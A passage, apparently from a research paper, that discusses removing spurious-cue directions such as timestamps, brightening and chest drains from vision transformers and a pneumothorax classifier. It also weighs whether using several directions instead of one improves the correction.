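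The vision transformers also suggest that the chosen directions must capture most of the cue. In Pahde and colleagues' transformer, a single direction ranked the brightened and timestamped images well, but removing it barely changed the predictions. In the pneumothorax experiment, eight directions worked better than one, perhaps because drains vary in side, course and position. That experiment used a frozen encoder and a new linear classifier, so the two results are only loosely comparable. It would be easy to test whether using several directions would also correct the transformers that using one did not.
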